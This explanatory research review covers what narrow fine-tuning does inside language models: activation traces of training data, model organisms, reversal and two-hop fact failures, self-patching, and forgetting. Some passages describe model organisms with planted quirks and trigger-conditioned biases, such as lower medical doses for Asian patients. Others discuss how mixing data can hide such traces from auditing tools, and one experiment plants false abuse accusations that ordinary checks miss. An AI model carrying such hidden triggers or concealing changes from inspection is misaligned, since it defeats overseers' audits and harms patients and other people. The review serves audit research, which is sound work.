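The experiment covered three models, each trained on three of the false-fact sets. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. Loss on general text fell for Qwen3 1.7B and the Llama 3.2 model but rose slightly for Gemma 3 1B.

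The Gemma result must be compared with the damage that any such edit does. A random vector makes a poor control because it may point in a direction that the later layers ignore. The researchers instead took differences between the original model's activations at pairs of random tokens in chat text, which lie in directions the model does use. Edits along 64 of these had almost no effect in the other two models but a larger effect in Gemma. The researchers think that fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far from the original that inserting original values in any direction disrupted it. Gemma's rise on general text was about as large as the control's, so it is evidence neither for nor against a shortcut. On the fine-tuning data, the effect was well above the control's even in Gemma.

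These results support the idea of a shortcut only for false-fact documents and only as measured by loss. The test did not measure whether the models still asserted the false facts after the edit. A higher loss could come entirely from worse predictions of ordinary baking vocabulary.

How does training produce a constant shift in the first place? *The Balloon Effect* (2026) traces one in models that acquired a preference through seemingly unrelated data, as the cat model did. Suppose that the neurons in a late layer have activations $\bar a + a'$, where $\bar a$ is the same at every token position and $a'$ varies. If fine-tuning changes their outgoing weights by $\Delta W$, it adds

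$$\Delta W(\bar a + a') = \Delta W\,\bar a + \Delta W\,a'$$

and the first term is a constant. In the models studied, the constant part of the neurons' activation accounted for 91 to 99% of the shift in output scores, so the weight change promoted the favored name everywhere. The effect did not depend on a handful of neurons. The 32 most consistently active ones in each layer carried only 13% of it in a Qwen model and 4% in a Llama model.

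### Mixing in unrelated text

A constant push toward one subject helps during training only if all the training text is about that subject. Minder and colleagues therefore kept their 40,000 false-fact documents and added general web text, from 4,000 passages (a ratio of 1 to 0.1) up to 80,000 (1 to 2). They also measured how well the model had learned the false facts by combining its results on multiple-choice questions, open questions and questions about which of two accounts was true.

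Mixing in even the smallest amount of other data weakened the trace considerably. At 1 to 1, no agent averaged a score above 2, and at 1 to 2 steering had almost no effect, although a few relevant tokens still appeared for Qwen3 1.7B. In the Llama model, the trace fell to the level of the controls at 1 to 0.1, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Mixing reduced this learning much less in the other two models. In models trained on harmful advice, adding ordinary chats weakened the trace but the models remained misaligned, so the behavior does not need a strong trace.

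It is surprising that so little unrelated text has such a large effect. Let $b$ be the strength of a constant push, with 1 the best value for the narrow documents and 0 the best for other text, and let the loss grow with the squared distance from the best value. If a share $m$ of the training text is unrelated, training minimizes

$$(1-m)(b-1)^2 + m\,b^2$$

and ends at $b = 1-m$. At a ratio of 1 to 0.1 that is 0.91, a drop of only 9%. Both methods of reading the vector also rescale it, so a slightly weaker push in the same direction should be about as readable as before. One possible explanation is that a real network has an option this calculation leaves out, which is to apply the push only when the text is on the subject. An average over unrelated passages would then no longer contain it, even though the shortcut still operated on text like the training data.

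The removal test on models trained at 1 to 2 fits this explanation but does not establish it. On the fine-tuning data, removing the direction had roughly half its former effect, so the direction still mattered there. On general text, removing it now raised the loss slightly.

Some of the signal also remains in the model's outputs. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the original and fine-tuned models gave each possible next token in general text. They listed the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counted which tokens appeared most often across the lists. This method found more relevant tokens than the activation readings at every mixing ratio up to 1 to 2, and it led to better descriptions from an agent. The counts can detect a token whose score rises consistently but stays too low for the model to produce it. A mixed dataset may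 therefore still leave evidence of its subject in the outputs when the activation readings fail to reveal it.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dispute that mixing dependably hides the trace. They trained 61 model organisms from two models of about one billion parameters, using seven methods and three harmless quirks: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then examined the models with several tools, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

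When behavior was held constant, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the oracles substantially less accurate in two of eight comparisons, substantially more accurate in two, and about as accurate in the other four. Logit lens readings pointed moderately toward a weaker trace in models trained on the mixed data, but many readings were too faint to count.

In the earlier result, mixing may have weakened the trace because the model learned less of what the narrow data teaches, which matching the behavior controls for. This may explain much of the result for the Llama model, but it fits Qwen and Gemma less well, since they kept most of the false facts. Szablewski and colleagues also collected activation differences on chat data instead of the opening tokens of web text, and their mixed-in chat data contained many duplicates. Mixing clearly weakened the trace in the original setting,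 but it doesn't do so reliably in others.

### More examples, stronger trace

The trace was strongest when the model trained on many documents that were all alike. When Minder and colleagues cut the number of documents for two of the false-fact sets in Qwen3 1.7B, the trace weakened, and the model learned the false facts less well. The trace also weakened when they added unrelated text to the dataset. The weaker trace with fewer documents is the opposite of what we would expect on the simplest version of the claim about small datasets, under which a model should lean on shortcuts most when it has few examples.

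This agrees with the calculation for the 200 apologies, where the shared feature contributed a larger part of the answer as the number of examples grew. But fewer documents also meant fewer training steps, so the amount of training may explain the result, regardless of the number of distinct documents. Testing this would require repeating a small set until the model had taken as many steps as it did with the large one.

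A small, narrow dataset can leave almost no trace. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions, such as choosing a low dose when the patient is Asian. Each bias had 1,500 training examples with the trigger and 500 without it. They applied the same first-five-token reading and converted it into a score, where 100% means the reading reveals nothing about the training. Every model trained without added chat data scored at least 98.9%. Models trained on false cake-baking documents, from the suite of Szablewski and colleagues, scored about 75 to 78%.

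The medical datasets differ from the cake documents in more than size. Their 500 examples without the trigger have the ordinary answer as the target, so a constant push toward the biased answer would have raised the loss on them. The model was also trained only to choose an answer, so it had no long passages about a subject to imitate. The comparison is evidence that narrowness alone does not guarantee a readable trace, but it doesn't isolate the reason.

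Broader training leaves a weaker trace. Minder and colleagues compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models and found little or no trace of the chat training. The one exception was seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, and they could not tell whether these reflected the training data. Three models for interpreting medical, food and satellite images fell between the chat models and those trained on false facts. Their training examples were less alike than the false-fact documents. Their token lists revealed almost nothing, and steering had a small effect. Even so, an agent given these results described the training better without sending any prompts than an agent that could only chat with the model did with 50. The models differ in more than the variety of their data, so this pattern supports, but does not prove, the idea that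 training on similar examples leaves a stronger trace.

### What the average leaves out

The trace isn't evidence that a model has memorized particular examples. Averaging the activation difference over thousands of unrelated passages leaves only what the model adds to all of them, and steering with that average produces text with the subject and general format of the training data, such as the opening of a baking manual. The clearest example is the cat model, which was trained only on numbers. Patchscope still turned its activation difference into "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", words that the model could not have copied from its training data.

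The features that training examples share can be quite superficial. Kocher and colleagues sorted one model's promoted tokens into groups that tended to rise together. The model had been trained on false claims about cakes and about code comments, and the tokens for these two subjects formed separate groups. A third group consisted almost entirely of word fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings of the synthetic documents.

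The constant shift is also only part of the change from fine-tuning. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured how far activations moved in 20 versions of each of several models fine-tuned on the word-guessing game. They moved roughly three to five times as far on prompts from the game as on neutral prompts. Most of what the models learned therefore appears only on inputs that resemble the training data, and the average over unrelated text can't show whether that part is a rule, another shortcut or a store of individual items.

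In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, mathematics, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools, using 2,000 examples for each of the first three tasks and 50 for the last. Chopra then compared the original and fine-tuned models' activations on new examples of the same task. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, never fell below 0.96.

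Such a figure looks like almost no change, but it is compatible with a sizable one. If fine-tuning adds a vector at right angles to the original activation, a similarity of 0.96 means that the added vector is 29% as long as the original. Chopra also rewrote the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which people can label. The features changed much more than the raw activations, and the change was greatest in the late layers. These are the similarities at layer 22 of 26 at the end of training:

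| Task | Raw activations | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The autoencoder was trained only on the original model. Its features switch off completely below a threshold, so a small shift in an activation can change which features are active. The lower numbers are therefore partly an artifact of the autoencoder.

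Chopra subtracted the average change in activations before searching for the main directions of change. The remaining change was still far from random. In an early layer, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the remaining variation, depending on the task. In the late layer, the largest direction chosen for study accounted for only 17 to 33%. Fine-tuning also disturbed features with no evident connection to the task. Chopra did not vary the size of the datasets or compare them with more diverse ones, so the results don't show whether the datasets' small size or their lack of diversity is responsible.

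### Model organisms as test cases

Researchers often test a method for inspecting models by checking whether it can uncover a property they planted in a model organism. If narrow training leaves a trace of its subject in every activation, the method may succeed by detecting that trace, which an ordinary model would not have. Minder and colleagues therefore warn against treating narrowly trained organisms as stand-ins for models with broader training, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the intended property.

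The later disagreement over mixing makes it risky to rely on that recommendation alone. Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method, the original model and the source of the data all strongly affected how easily their tools found a quirk, even though the models showed it about equally often. The ranking of methods also changed from one quirk to another. Two approaches often produced organisms that were hard to interpret: putting the quirk into the model's original preference training, in which it learns to favor one answer over another, and training a new model on an existing organism's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk in models trained on another organism's answers 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% in directly trained ones.

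A model organism, which is a model trained to show a chosen behavior, may be easy to read from its activations partly because its training data has an unnatural style, which a model trained on the organism's ordinary answers does not pick up. If this explanation is right, part of the trace reflects how researchers wrote the data and not the behavior they wanted to teach.

Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason to do so, because it left a mark of its own. In all six of their comparisons it made the model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original's, for instance because bulleted lists became more common. They prefer to blend the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

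$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

In one model with an age bias, the bias was about as frequent at $q = 0.8$ as before. At lower values of $q$, the model's medical accuracy and reasoning style were closer to the original model's, but at 0.6 and below the bias was too weak for the model to serve as a test case.

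## Why can a model recite a new fact yet fail to use it?

To study how a model stores individual facts, researchers teach it new facts until it can recite them, then ask questions that require the same facts in another form. Models often fail these questions. In the best-known failure, which Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse, a model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" usually can't name Bob's wife.

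*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal test as training a model on a fact that links A to B by some relation, then asking for A, given B and the inverse relation. A fair test has to use the inverse relation because simply swapping the two names isn't always valid. For example, "Alice is a doctor" doesn't imply that any given doctor is Alice.

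The failure seems to come from word order in the training data. In the controlled experiments of *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), accuracy in the two directions became nearly identical once the training data contained both orders, so the models could handle inverse relations. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the failure is not an absolute limit of models that predict text from left to right. Changing the fine-tuning data of a one-billion-parameter model raised its success on reversed questions from near zero to 50%.

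### Biographies first, or mixed with questions

A model can also learn a fact as a statement but fail to use it to answer a question. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people and then on questions about some of them. The models correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about the others. When biographies and questions were mixed together in training, accuracy was 88.6%.

In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied this question by fine-tuning three pretrained models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters. They invented 10,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each, giving the person's birth date, birth city, university, job, employer and blood type, always in that order. The wording of each sentence was drawn from a set of 21 to 33 templates. They also wrote six questions about each person, such as "What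 is the job of Meghan Charles?"

All the models trained on every biography but on questions about only half the people. Two-stage training presented the biographies first and then the questions, while mixed training presented both together in random order. On questions about the other half, the models with mixed training scored more than 38 percentage points higher than those trained in two stages. These questions used the same six wordings as the training questions, so the models had to generalize to new people but not to new phrasing.

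Both kinds of model could complete most of the biographies and answer nearly all the questions from training, so the two-stage models had not simply failed to learn. The amount of training also probably doesn't explain the difference, since the batch sizes and update counts imply that the Llama and Pythia models processed roughly as many examples with either kind of training. Although the dataset contains 10,000 biographies, it is narrow because each person has only one biography and the order of its sentences never changes.

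### Comparing a biography with a question

Just before a model produces Meghan Charles's job, it has an activation from which its last layers produce the answer. Zhang and colleagues recorded this activation at a late layer, once in the biography and once in the question. They define representation consistency as the cosine similarity between the two:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\langle U^\top h^{\text{qa}},\, U^\top h^{\text{bio}}\rangle}{\lVert U^\top h^{\text{qa}}\rVert\,\lVert U^\top h^{\text{bio}}\rVert}$$

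Here $h^{\text{qa}}$ is the activation from the question and $h^{\text{bio}}$ is the activation from the biography. The matrix $U$ keeps only directions that matter for recalling the fact, so that differences in formatting don't affect the score. Recall usually failed when consistency was below a certain threshold. For the job attribute, 76% of people were above this threshold after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training.

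The threshold is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose $U$ partly to separate successes from failures. They favored directions in which the difference between the two activations was similar across successful recalls and varied widely across failed ones. Some link between consistency and recall is therefore built into the measure.

Their second measure, the inconsistency-induced failure ratio, doesn't use $U$. They trained a linear probe on activations from questions to predict the first token of the answer, then applied the same probe to activations from both formats:

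$$\text{IFR} = \frac{A_{\text{bio}} - A_{\text{qa}}}{A_{\text{bio}}}$$

$A_{\text{bio}}$ is the probe's accuracy on activations from biographies, and $A_{\text{qa}}$ is its accuracy on activations from questions. If the probe found the right job for 90% of people from their biographies but for only 30% from the questions, the ratio would be 0.67, meaning that two thirds of the jobs it could read from the biographies could not be read from the questions. In the Llama model, the ratio was low for every attribute after mixed training and high after two-stage training.

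Zhang and colleagues call this causal evidence that inconsistency makes recall fail. But a biography and a question differ in many ways, and the comparison doesn't isolate which difference matters. When the researchers replaced the biography with a short statement about the person's job, the probe did about as well as on the question. So the rest of the biography must be what helps, not the use of a statement instead of a question.

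In the other test, they gave the model only a person's name and the words that introduce the job, as in "Meghan Charles was involved in work as". After mixed training, a classifier reading the model's final activations kept 81.6% of the accuracy it had with the full biography up to that point, compared with only 47.8% after two-stage training. Like the two-weight model described earlier, the two-stage model evidently relied on accompanying cues, identifying the job partly from the birth date, birthplace and university that always came before it but don't appear in a question.

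### The gradient account

Mixed training helps the model answer questions about people even when it never trained on questions about them. According to Zhang and colleagues, this is because the joint loss pushes activations from biographies and questions toward a common target. Training on one format at a time lets each format develop its own target.

To test this, they computed two gradients at the same late layer for each held-out person, one from the biography loss and one from the question loss. The model had never trained on questions about these people, so the second gradient shows the update that training on them would have made. For facts the mixed model recalled correctly, the two gradients stayed closely aligned throughout training, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to 1. In two-stage training, the gradients diverged sharply while the model learned the biographies. Their alignment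 jumped when training on the questions began but stayed below 0.7.

Training on questions about some people may reward weights that find a fact from a name and a relation, and the model may then use those weights to store everyone's biography. In two-stage training, the questions come after the model has fitted the biographies. The loss on the biographies is low by then, so nothing pushes the model to store the same facts again under a different cue.

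The weights offer some support. In the mixed Llama model, weights that both formats had changed strongly made up about 9% of those relevant to recall, yet resetting and freezing them removed more than half of the model's accuracy. The two-stage model had fewer such weights, and they contributed less. The gradient measurements are weaker evidence because they use the same fitted directions $U$, and because alignment and recall could rise together without one causing the other.

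### Facts that do not combine

Many questions require two facts, and here fine-tuned models do much worse. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, call the distance between reciting facts and reasoning with them the Knowing-Using Gap. They took facts from a biomedical and an academic database and checked that the original models could answer at most 6% of questions about them. They then fine-tuned the models on single-fact questions such as these:

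- Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo? (IGFBP3)
- Which drug targets the gene or protein IGFBP3? (Mecasermin)

One two-step test question was "Which drug targets the genes or proteins that are expressed in embryo?" To answer it without writing out the intermediate step, a model has to recall that IGFBP3 is expressed in embryo and then recall which drug targets it. After 50 passes over 1,000 facts, six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters recited 97% to nearly 100% of the facts but answered only 5 to 18% of the two-step questions.

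Training on more facts did not help. With training sets of 100 to 10,000 facts, memorization stayed near 100% and accuracy on two-step questions stayed between 8 and 18%. The problem was the lack of variety in the questions, since every training example asked for one fact and none asked the model to combine two.

The models did far better when asked what two facts had in common, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. Their accuracy was 77 to 98%, probably because the answer was the word they had memorized for each fact separately. So the models had difficulty when they had to use a memorized answer as the input to another lookup, but not necessarily with every new kind of question.

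When the researchers trained a model only on the facts needed for one two-step question, it answered that question correctly by the end of training in 30 to 61% of cases. When it succeeded, it usually did so several passes through the data after memorizing the facts.

### Self-patching step by step

Dai and colleagues suspected that the facts were present in some layers but missing from the ones that combine them. They tested this with self-patching, a form of activation patching that moves a model's own activations between layers. For the question about the embryo, it works as follows:

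1. Run the fine-tuned model on the two-step question and save its residual stream at the word "embryo" after one layer, say layer 27.
2. Run the same question again. At an earlier layer, say layer 18, overwrite the residual stream at "embryo" with the saved copy.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer is now Mecasermin.
4. Repeat this for every pair of source and target layers.

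When source and target are the same, nothing changes, so these cases serve as the baseline. If another source-target pair produces the right answer, the model had a useful activation in one place and lacked it in another. No information comes from outside the model or the question.

The table gives the results for Qwen-2.5-3B, which has 36 layers and had memorized 99.7% of the biomedical facts. In the unrelated-activation control, the researchers inserted an activation from a different, randomly chosen question. In the chain-of-thought control, they asked the model to write out two reasoning steps before answering.

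| Condition | Two-step accuracy | Layers tried per question |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 11.4% | None |
| Unrelated activation | 18.4% | 36, with the same source and target layer |
| Chain of thought | 28.8% | None |
| Self-patching | 54.2% | All 1,296 pairs |

The most effective patches moved activations from early or late layers into the middle ones. Dai and colleagues also repeated the scan during training. In runs where the model eventually answered the two-step question, some patch often fully restored the answer as soon as the model had memorized the facts. This happened in 73% of such runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, though only 12% of the unpatched models could answer by then. As training continued, patching worked between more pairs of layers, until the model could answer without a patch.

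In failed runs, this spread stopped too early, which the researchers attribute to the shrinking derivative described earlier.

### How much does the choice of layers inflate the recovery?

The 54.2% is the share of questions for which at least one of the 1,296 layer pairs yields the right answer, and the successful pair can differ from question to question. With so many attempts, the method will sometimes succeed by luck. The control with unrelated activations doesn't correct for this, because it had only 36 attempts per question.

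A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The control rescued about 7.9% of the questions that the model otherwise got wrong. If its 36 attempts were independent, each would have succeeded with probability $q$, where

$$1-(1-q)^{36} = 0.079, \qquad q \approx 0.0023$$

If the 1,296 attempts were independent, the control would then rescue $1-(1-q)^{1296}$, or about 95%, of those questions, which is more than self-patching did. The true figure would be much lower because neighboring layers have similar activations, so the attempts are far from independent. But we can't determine how much lower from the control as performed.

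In another experiment, Dai and colleagues took about 500 models that had each memorized the facts for one question but still failed it, and moved activations at different positions in the question. Moving those of the first entity, like "embryo" in the example, succeeded in 64% of cases, compared with 14% at a random position and 5% at the marker that begins the text. If every position got the same search over layers, luck accounts for only a modest part of the effect. However, the comparison is imperfect because a random word may have less influence on the answer.

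The researchers describe the best-pair result as an upper bound. A fairer estimate would use some of the questions to choose one pair of layers and the rest to test it.

Part of the low chain-of-thought score may reflect formatting, so the comparison may understate the model's ability. An answer counted as wrong if it lacked the label "Answer:", which a model trained on bare answers might well leave out. Consistent with this, asking for reasoning lowered the same model's accuracy from 80% to 39% on questions about what two facts have in common.

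### A patch at a fixed place

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a similar failure without searching for the best layers for each question. Shi fine-tuned models on false facts about people and things the models already knew, such as that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, then asked for the official language of Lipnitskaya's country of citizenship. Answering takes two steps, and the bridge between them is the unnamed country, whose language the models already knew from pretraining.

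Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could recite the new facts almost perfectly but answered only about 30% of 213 such questions. On the Latvia question, one fine-tuned model answered "Latvia", which is the bridge itself. Mistakes of this kind made up between 25 and 56% of the errors.

Shi then replaced the activation at the end of the phrase describing the bridge with one recorded at the new entity's name as the original model processed "This is about Latvia". Inserting it at a middle layer raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. Inserting an unrelated entity's activation in the same place gave at most 20%.

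This control is fairer than the one in the self-patching study, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The patch supplies the bridge (the result of the first step) from outside, so the experiment shows that the model can still perform the second step when given the right bridge, but not that fine-tuning had stored a usable version of it in another layer.

Fine-tuning explains only part of the failure. Before any editing, the same models combined two facts from their pretraining only about half the time, so the baseline for the 30% figure is roughly 50%, not 100%.

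### Two attempts at a remedy

Dai and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training method, layer-wise representation self-distillation. While the model learns single facts, an extra loss pulls the first entity's activation at a middle layer toward its activation at a later one:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}\frac{\lVert h_i^{\text{middle}} - h_i^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}{\lVert h_i^{\text{late}}\rVert^2}$$

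$T$ is the set of tokens in the entity's name, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the extra loss. The method treats the late activation as a fixed target, so only the middle activation moves toward it. The method uses the same layers for all questions, and the finished model needs no patching.

With $\lambda = 1$, two-step accuracy rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen-2.5-3B and from 8.5% to 16.6% in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Two Llama models gained about two percentage points each. Memorization barely declined. The improvement appeared with every random seed, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but it is much smaller than the jump to 54% from self-patching. Training on a fixed pair isn't the same as patching it, so the difference doesn't measure the inflation exactly, but it does show that this method turns little of the apparent potential into correct answers.

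When Shi tested the same method on the edited facts, it reached only 11 to 25% accuracy, compared with 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. It also damaged other knowledge, most severely in Llama-3-8B. Perhaps the results disagree because Shi's facts contradicted what the model had learned, so the late layer may not have had a clean version of the new entity to copy.

Shi's own remedy, LEGIBLE, instead trains the model so that the phrase "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya" produces the activation that "Latvia" produces in the original model. A second term keeps the activations for other people's countries unchanged. Although training included no two-step questions, accuracy rose to between 62 and 71%, higher than the models achieved with their own pretrained facts. Adding practice questions from an existing method, written to teach the use of each new fact, helped little on this test.

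### Memorizing through a meaningless token

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (Wu, Das and colleagues, 2026) found that more rote learning made facts more usable, which suggests that rote learning is not what makes them unusable. Models first memorized invented pairs joined by a meaningless token. For example, a model repeatedly saw "Gene Finley X Cody Ross", with the same X in all 100 facts about mothers and a different token for each of four other relations. The model could not tell from these strings what X meant.

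In a second phase, the researchers trained the model on an ordinary question such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" for some of the pairs. They then tested it on the remaining pairs and on ten new wordings. These are the results for 100 facts about authors, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and a single wording in the second phase:

| Passes while memorizing | Facts in second phase | Accuracy, trained wording | Accuracy, new wordings |
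|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 50 | 94% | 89% |
| 20 | 50 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 1 | 100% | 76% |

Training on one fact in one wording in the second phase was enough for the model to retrieve most of the other 99 facts in wordings it had not trained on. This took eight passes, compared with one pass when the second phase used 50 facts. The model did poorly on new wordings after three memorization passes because it could recite only 48% of the facts at that point. It had memorized all of them by the sixth pass, but more repetition still helped. The average probability it assigned to the right answer in new wordings rose from 0.41 after six passes to 0.69 after twenty.

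The ability extended to German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the second phase used only English. Models from four families, with up to about 15 billion parameters, also improved greatly after the second phase.

Activations changed in a matching way. Wu and colleagues compared the activations for a name followed by the meaningless token with those for the same relation expressed in ordinary words. In the second phase, the cosine similarity to new wordings rose from 0.58 to 0.71, while the similarity to unrelated prompts stayed at 0.50. The model had apparently connected the token, and all the facts stored under it, to the meaning of the question.

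The scores are somewhat generous. An answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in 50 generated tokens, and the model averaged 36% on this test across the five relations even before the second phase. Most invented subjects also had only one fact, so the model rarely had to choose between several facts about the same person. However, the model wasn't just repeating the name it associated with each person, because the probability of the right answer stayed low after unrelated prompts.

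Averages over all five relations also help separate the effect of dataset size from that of repeated wording. Accuracy on new wordings was 79% with 100 facts in one wording and 89% with ten facts in ten wordings. If every fact appeared in every wording, both sets had 100 examples, so size doesn't explain the difference. With ten facts, adding a second wording raised accuracy from 58% to 88%, though four or eight wordings did slightly worse than two. The number of examples mattered too, since 100 facts in one wording did better than ten.

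The evidence is weaker for harder uses of the facts. After memorizing facts about mothers and training on reversed questions for some of them, the model correctly answered 26% of reversed questions about the others, compared with none before. This is progress on the reversal curse, but the usual test gives the model no reversed examples to train on. On two-step questions, accuracy was 14% with up to 15 memorization passes and 36% with 20, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, it was 16% after both 15 and 20 passes.

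In a further experiment, after the model had memorized harmless facts about 100 mother-child pairs, the researchers trained it on statements that the mother in 50 of those pairs was abusing her child. The model then made the same accusation about the other 50 pairs. It still answered the original questions correctly, so checking those answers would not have revealed the change.

### Which cues can reach the fact?

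The results on biographies and on the meaningless token look contradictory. In both studies, a model memorized facts and then trained on questions about some of them. It mostly failed on the remaining facts in the biography study but mostly succeeded in the meaningless-token study, so learning facts before questions can't be harmful in itself.

A better explanation is that the models stored the facts under different kinds of cues. Wu and colleagues' model could find a fact only from a name and a token, X, that was the same for every fact of that kind. The question supplied the name, so the model only needed to learn that "Who is … 's mother?" means the same as X. A single example can teach this for all 100 facts. In the biographies, the model learned to find a person's job partly from their birthday, birthplace and university. This combination is different for each person, so no question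 about one person can teach the model to do without it for another.

Two results from Wu and colleagues also fit this explanation. When their model memorized names and answers with no token between them, the second phase did not work. When it memorized the facts in an ordinary wording instead, it could later transfer to another wording. So the cue can be meaningful, as long as later training can reuse it.

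No experiment has yet compared the two cases directly. The biographies contained 60,000 facts, six for each person, while Wu and colleagues used 500. A test would keep the 10,000 people and the two-stage order but present each fact in a separate sentence, or shuffle the sentences so that the university no longer always comes before the job. If cues are the explanation, the two-stage models should answer far more questions about the held-out people.

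Two-step questions fail for a related reason. In the embryo example, the model learned to find the drug from the written name IGFBP3, but the two-step question doesn't contain that name. At best, the model computes an activation for the name partway through its layers, and single-fact training never uses the name in that form.

Experiments with small transformers trained from scratch support this. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on invented single facts and on two-step questions built from some of them. After long training, the model answered new two-step questions if their second fact had already served as the second step in other training questions, even if it had seen the first fact only on its own. Accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact had appeared only on its own.

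They explain this by what the upper layers learn. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. For a two-step question, the lower layers find the bridge, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact, which they never learned to do for facts seen in isolation. When the researchers ran the same layers a second time with the bridge as an input, the model generalized to the cases it had failed. Du and colleagues' small transformers had also trained on two-step questions, and they still computed the intermediate person after memorizing false answers.

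This also suggests why the interventions help. Chain of thought puts the name IGFBP3 into the text, where the model can use it as the cue it trained on. Self-patching moves a late activation to a middle layer, which gives it a second pass through the layers in between, so some of the benefit may come from extra computation. LEGIBLE makes the description of the bridge resemble its written name.

Sameness in the training data can therefore help or hurt. Attaching the same meaningless token to 100 facts made the data extremely narrow, but it left a single connection for later training to teach. Biographies that gave their facts in a fixed order had far more varied wording, yet the model tied the facts to context that questions leave out. Adding more single-fact questions about genes and drugs made no difference, because none of them required the model to start from an answer it had worked out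 itself.

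## Does narrow training erase older abilities or only suppress them?

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's older abilities. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since at least 1989. They usually measure it as a drop in accuracy on an old task, but the drop doesn't show whether training erased information the task requires or left it in place and changed what the model does with it. A model can store information without being able to use it, as when it recites a new fact but can't answer questions with it. The same could be true of the information behind older abilities.

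### Probes that succeed where the outputs fail

Some of the early evidence comes from BERT, a 12-layer language model that Google released in 2018. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned it separately on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and parsing sentences. They then trained small classifiers to read eight kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech or which person a pronoun refers to, from each model's activations. No score dropped by more than three points. The classifier that named the relation between two things in a sentence scored 79.5 on the original model, 77.0 on the lowest-scoring fine-tuned model and 39.0 on a network with random weights.

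Models fine-tuned to compare sentences often ignore syntax and rely on shortcuts, such as how many words the two sentences share. Syntax was still readable from their activations, so learning the shortcut had not erased the information needed for a better rule. The training sets for sentence comparison and question answering held about 433,000 and 100,000 examples, so these results are about training on a single type of task, not on few examples.

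In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of forgetting. They trained an image classifier on half of the classes in a dataset and then on the other half. Its accuracy on the first half fell from 85% to about 64%, but the accuracy of a new linear probe on the network's last block of layers fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from a mismatch between the changed features and an output layer fitted to the old ones. In the extreme case, training could shuffle the order of the features, which would ruin the network's answers without losing any information.

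The loss was larger after a longer series of tasks. Once a similar network had learned ten groups of classes in turn, its accuracy on the first group was down from 82% to 21%, while a new probe reached 65% on that group.

A new probe, trained after fine-tuning, adapts to the model's new encoding, so it can miss a change that affects the rest of the model. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) therefore also tested old probes, trained on BERT before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning strongly affected the top layers, and the old probes showed a larger effect than the new ones. For example, after BERT had learned to label parts of speech, a new probe near the top of the network still scored 0.735, 0.1 lower than before fine-tuning. The top layers had kept much of the information, but the old probes' weaker results suggest that its form had partly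 changed.

Even training meant to delete knowledge from a model can leave that knowledge recoverable. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) examined seven methods for making an image classifier forget one class. Several reduced the classifier's accuracy on that class to zero, but a linear probe could still recognize the class well.

### Getting the old answers back

If an ability is only suppressed, a little retraining should restore it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using invented biographies so that they knew exactly what the model could have learned and when. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered.

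Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, the researchers took checkpoints from throughout this training, briefly retrained each one on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on that half was nearly 100% for checkpoints from the first 150 steps and still 96% for the final one.

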